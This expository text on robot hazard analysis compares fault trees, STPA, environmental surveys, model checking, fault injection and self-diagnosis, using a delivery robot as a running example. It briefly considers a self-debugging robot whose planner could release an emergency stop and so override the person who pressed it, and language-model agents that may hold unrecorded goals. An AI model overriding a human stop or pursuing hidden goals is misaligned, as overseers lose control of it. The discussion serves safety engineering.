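Somebody working down this tree may also realise that the trip home can take more than 20% of the battery. If that happens on 5% of the outings when the charge runs low, the chance rises to 0.1 × 0.055 = 0.0055, or about 1 outing in 180. The first answer was 11 times too low, though it looked just as precise. A fault tree can therefore expose a specification fault, but only if somebody thinks of the branch.

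Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the events are independent. Suppose the gauge reads too high only in frost, on 2% of frosty outings, and frost affects 5% of all outings. The overall rate is still 1 in 1,000. But if cold batteries run low on half of the frosty outings, low charge and a high reading coincide on

0.05 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.0005

of all outings, five times as often as the tree predicts.

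A fault tree for flat batteries also won't cover a robot turning back needlessly at 19% charge, because that is a different unwanted outcome and needs its own tree.

### When a correct command is unsafe

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to cover accidents in which every part works as designed. Analysts state the losses they want to avoid, draw a diagram of what controls what, and list the commands that pass between the controllers and the things they control. They then look for situations in which each command would be unsafe even if the machine carried it out perfectly. For the command "return to charger", the standard four cases could turn out like this:

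| Case | Example on the delivery robot | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Given when not needed | The battery is at 19%, the customer is 100 metres away, and finishing the job and going home would use 7% | Compare the charge with what the rest of the trip needs |
| Withheld when needed | The battery is at 25% and the trip home takes 30% | The same comparison, repeated throughout the trip |
| Mistimed | The reading drops below 20% halfway over a railway crossing, and the robot turns round on the tracks | Clear the crossing before turning |
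| Stopped too soon | The robot leaves its charger at 21% and has to turn back after 200 metres | Resume work only at a much higher charge |

Both errors in the 20% rule appear in the first two rows, which neither the parts list nor the first version of the fault tree contained. The analysts next work out why the robot might give the command at the wrong moment. It may have stored the wrong charge, which leads them to the gauge and its conversion tables. Somebody might then spot the mistyped figure, although testing the tables against a real battery would be quicker.

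Applying the same procedure to the Lewis satellite's command to disable its thrusters should have revealed the case in which only the thrusters were holding the craft steady, though this is easier to see after the loss. Analysts still have to imagine each dangerous situation, and STPA does not estimate how likely any of them is, so it can leave them with a long, unranked list of unsafe cases.

### Situations that have nothing to do with the task

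Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues at Bristol Robotics Laboratory write in *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (2014) that analysts may fail to imagine a whole class of situations. They found that the usual methods start from the robot's mission and so overlook whatever the robot meets by chance. Such encounters may make up most of what an autonomous robot has to deal with.

Dogramadzi and colleagues give the example of the published hazard analysis of the RobuWalker, a robot that helps people to stand up and walk. The robot can also cross a room by itself when its user calls it, but the analysis listed no hazards from anything else that might be in the room. They suggest that such gaps arise because researchers test personal robots in mock homes with most of the real hazards removed, and so have had little need to survey the hazards in real homes.

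The Bristol group's remedy is an environmental survey, which uses a new set of prompts to make analysts consider features of the surroundings unrelated to the mission. The group tried it in several small trials in 2011 and 2012. In a survey of the delivery robot's street, analysts might identify a child who climbs on the lid for a ride. "Return to charger" is then unsafe at any battery level, and analysts who thought only about batteries and parcels would miss this danger.

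No survey can be guaranteed to find every hazard, because nobody can set limits on what the robot will meet over its working life. Dogramadzi and colleagues explain that the methods help analysts cover the types of hazard systematically, but analysts must supply the particular events from their own knowledge and intuition.

### Searching every state

Model checking searches for some of the faults that engineers would otherwise have to imagine. Engineers describe a simplified version of the machine as a set of states and rules for moving between them. A program then checks every state the simplified machine can reach for one that breaks a stated requirement, and looks for loops in which the machine never achieves something it should.

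Here is a small model of the delivery robot. The customers live 600 metres from the depot, and the robot's position is a whole number of hundreds of metres from 0 to 6. Its charge is a whole percentage from 0 to 100. It is either delivering or recharging, and it either has a parcel or doesn't. That makes

7 × 101 × 2 × 2 = 2,828 states.

The robot uses 1% of its battery for every 100 metres it travels. It goes to its charger when the battery reading is below 20% and leaves when the reading is above 20%.

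The robot meets the requirement that it never runs flat in the street, because even if it turns back at 19% from the far end, it gets home with 13%. It does not meet the requirement that every parcel eventually arrives, and the program would print the loop that violates that requirement. In this loop, the robot charges from 17% to 21%, drives 200 metres, reads 19%, turns round and arrives back at the depot with 17%. It is then in the same state as it was eight steps earlier, and it will repeat those steps forever.

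A short trial could easily miss this loop. Each delivery uses 12% of the battery, so a robot that starts with a full charge delivers seven parcels before it fails to deliver the eighth. The loop disappears if the robot charges to 50% before resuming work, and the engineers can run the search again to confirm this.

The result holds only for the model, which contains no frost and assumes that the stored charge is always right, so checking it can't reveal the mistyped figure. The engineers could add errors in the reading, but each addition multiplies the number of states. Ten such robots sharing a charger have about 3 × 10³⁴ combined states. Practical tools can avoid much of that search, but they can't make every model small enough to check.

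Engineers can also sample a large model instead of searching all of it. *Quantitative Risk Assessment*, a report from the French laboratory Verimag, does this with statistical model checking, which combines simulation with statistical reasoning. The report uses the method to measure risk and to validate hand-designed components that detect faults and recover from them. If the risk is too high, designers can add a component or give an existing one a better recovery strategy. Sampling cannot rule out a failure, however. If the delivery robot never runs flat in 3,000 random simulated outings, its engineers can be 95% confident that the chance of it running flat is below about 1 in 1,000 per outing, but it could still happen.

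### Putting faults in on purpose

In fault injection, engineers deliberately introduce an error into a machine or a simulation of it and watch the result. On the delivery robot, they could overwrite the stored charge reading with 18% while the battery holds 45%. The robot would abandon its parcel, and they could then test whether a cross-check prevents this. But a true reading of 19% isn't an error, so they would have no reason to inject it and would probably miss the flaw in the 20% rule.

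LAAS, the Toulouse laboratory that built the command checker for the museum guide Rackham, used fault injection on robot planning software. In *Tolerance of Design Faults*, Powell, Arlat and colleagues explain that such a planner combines a general search program with a model of the robot's possible actions and their limits. An error in the model can produce a bad plan even if the search works perfectly.

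For protection, the laboratory's researchers deliberately wrote a second model differently. The original gave the robot's position as coordinates, while the second used named places. If one planner took too long, if its plan failed, or if some goals remained unmet, a small coordinating program switched to the planner with the other model.

The researchers compared two simulated planetary rovers, one with only the original model and one with both models. Each rover had to photograph rocks, send data to an orbiter at set times and return to its starting point. A software tool made 28 alterations to the original model. For each alteration, the researchers did 48 runs, repeating four missions three times in each of four sets of obstacles.

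Powell and colleagues counted a mission as failed if the rover missed any goal. By that measure, the second model improved the share of failed missions by 41% in the three simpler sets of obstacles. The improvement was 29% when they included the hardest set, whose long, thin obstacles often caused even a planner with no injected fault to fail.

The rover with two models and an injected fault still did worse than a rover with one sound model. It noticed a bad plan only when the plan failed during execution, and by then it could be too late to achieve some goals. The researchers considered checking each plan before the rover carried it out, but they left this out of the prototype because designing such a check was a separate research problem.

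The test also favored the two-model design in one way, because the tool altered only the original model. If the people who wrote the models had made the same wrong assumption in both, for instance about how fast the battery drains, switching between them would not have helped. Powell and colleagues acknowledge that three repeats are too few for statistics on any single combination of mission and obstacles.

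Injected faults can also reveal how a machine's diagnosis goes wrong. In the office robot's test mission, Crestani and colleagues combined real hardware with simulated sensors so they could introduce faults at will. An unexpected obstacle blocked the robot's way, and while avoiding it the robot lost track of its position on the map. The diagnosis software found two possible causes, a fault in the map-based estimate or wheel slip. The designers had decided to ignore slipping over short distances, so the software identified the map-based estimate as faulty, and the robot switched to working out its position from its wheels. This gave a very different position, the robot moved backwards when it shouldn't have, and a person had to take over.

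Crestani and colleagues believe the mission shows that their design is efficient and flexible. The robot travelled about 75 metres to its destination in less than five minutes. But one mission isn't enough to tell how often it would succeed, and a person had to help it after two separate problems.

### Which tests to repeat

NASA's two STEREO spacecraft, which observe the Sun, show how a fault can return after a test has found it. *STEREO Fault Protection Challenges and Lessons Learned* (Cancro and Trela, 2009) describes a plan with 31 tests of the spacecraft's protective responses. Ten core tests covered the responses that would keep a spacecraft safe until its next contact with the ground. The team ran these on both spacecraft and repeated them when the software changed. The other 21 tests had to succeed only once, on either spacecraft.

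One of the 21 tests simulated a fault in the oscillator that a craft uses to keep time. The craft stopped responding, and the engineers traced this to a software bug. After they fixed it, the test passed, and they never ran it again. The same flaw reappeared in later software releases. The engineers had repeated the core tests on the new software, but not the oscillator test, because the operators had a way to work around the fault. The flaw was discovered only because another team borrowed the tests to validate a simulator.

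The team planned 81 runs, with three of each core test on each craft and one of each other test. Treating all 31 tests as core tests would have taken 186 runs. Each run lasted four to eight hours, and the team also had to review the results. It ended up with 113 runs, including those it had to redo, and more than 4 billion measurements. Repeating only the core tests and any test that has ever failed would take fewer runs than repeating everything. Cancro and Trela concede that the team arguably should have moved the oscillator test into the core set after its first failure.

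### Robots that test themselves

Some faults will get past every test, and a robot could look for those while it works. Thierauf and Scheutz, in *Self-Debugging Robots*, programmed a wheeled, one-armed robot to do this. They gave it a diagram that links eight checks, such as whether its motion sensors match the movement of its wheels, to the systems each check depends on, and links those systems to ten possible problems. When a check fails, the robot halts its plan and lists the problems that could explain the failure. It then looks for a test that is relevant to about half of them, so that either result rules out many.

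In one demonstration, something covered the head camera of a robot, so the robot detected obstacles wherever it turned. It tried to see a marker on its gripper and couldn't, which meant either the camera or the arm might be at fault. It then held the gripper in front of its laser scanner, and the scanner detected the gripper, so the arm was working. The robot swept its arm across the camera, removed the obstruction and continued on its way.

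This diagnosis is also a protective response, and it can interrupt the task. Narrowing ten problems down to one takes up to four tests, even if each test halves the list. Four 30-second tests would keep the delivery robot still for two minutes, possibly on a railway crossing. A check that failed by chance would also stop a robot with no fault. The demonstrations don't measure how much working time the tests take up, so they can't show whether a robot that debugs itself completes more tasks than one that calls a technician at once.

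Thierauf and Scheutz also assume a fault doesn't come and go. Their robot avoids repeating a test whose result it already has, so it could miss a loose cable that happened to work during the test. They drew most of the diagram by hand, and the robot can repair only problems that people have listed with an action that solves them.

One of the ten listed problems, an activated emergency stop, needs particular care because the software treats it like a broken arm, as a condition to remove if possible. In the demonstration the robot could not move, so all its tests failed and it called for help. But if its designers had given it an action that releases a software stop, the planner could have used that action to override the person who pressed the button.

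### Language-model agents

Suppose that a language model controls the delivery robot, with the instruction to deliver everything today and look after its battery. An FMEA needs parts with known functions, but the model is a single part made of billions of learned numbers. No document records which of them make it protect the battery, or whether it has picked up other goals. The FMEA could list "goes home when it shouldn't" as a failure, but that only restates the problem. A fault tree needs a probability for the same event, and that probability changes with the wording of the instruction. The number of possible inputs alone makes model checking fail. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible messages of just 100 tokens.

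STPA works better, at least at first, because the model still acts through a short list of commands. "Return to charger" is unsafe in the same four cases whether a threshold or a language model gives it. Analysts then have trouble explaining why the model would give the command at the wrong moment, because they have no rule to inspect. They can write requirements for the model but can't show from its design that it will meet them.

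Fault injection doesn't require access to the model's internals, and some recent experiments on agents are effectively a form of it. In 2026, Chen cut a rule out of an agent's summary, then confirmed the cause by putting the rule back. The 2025 low-battery test at Andon Labs had no such comparison.

Testing is difficult because there are so many combinations to try. The LAAS design uses 28 faults and 48 runs per fault, or 1,344 runs for one rover. At 20 minutes each, these take about 19 days of simulation. Repeating them with 20 wordings of the instruction would take more than a year on one simulator, and an update to the model could make the results out of date before the tests finished. Running many simulators at once would be faster, but 20 wordings would still be a tiny sample of what customers and managers might write.

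Engineers can get more from the older methods by applying them to a small program between the model and the motors, like the checker on Rackham. Such a program is simple enough for them to list its parts and search all its states. It could block any move that would leave too little charge for the trip home. It could also reject an early return to the charger, but it couldn't make the model carry on with its deliveries, so the robot might stand at the gate with the parcel.
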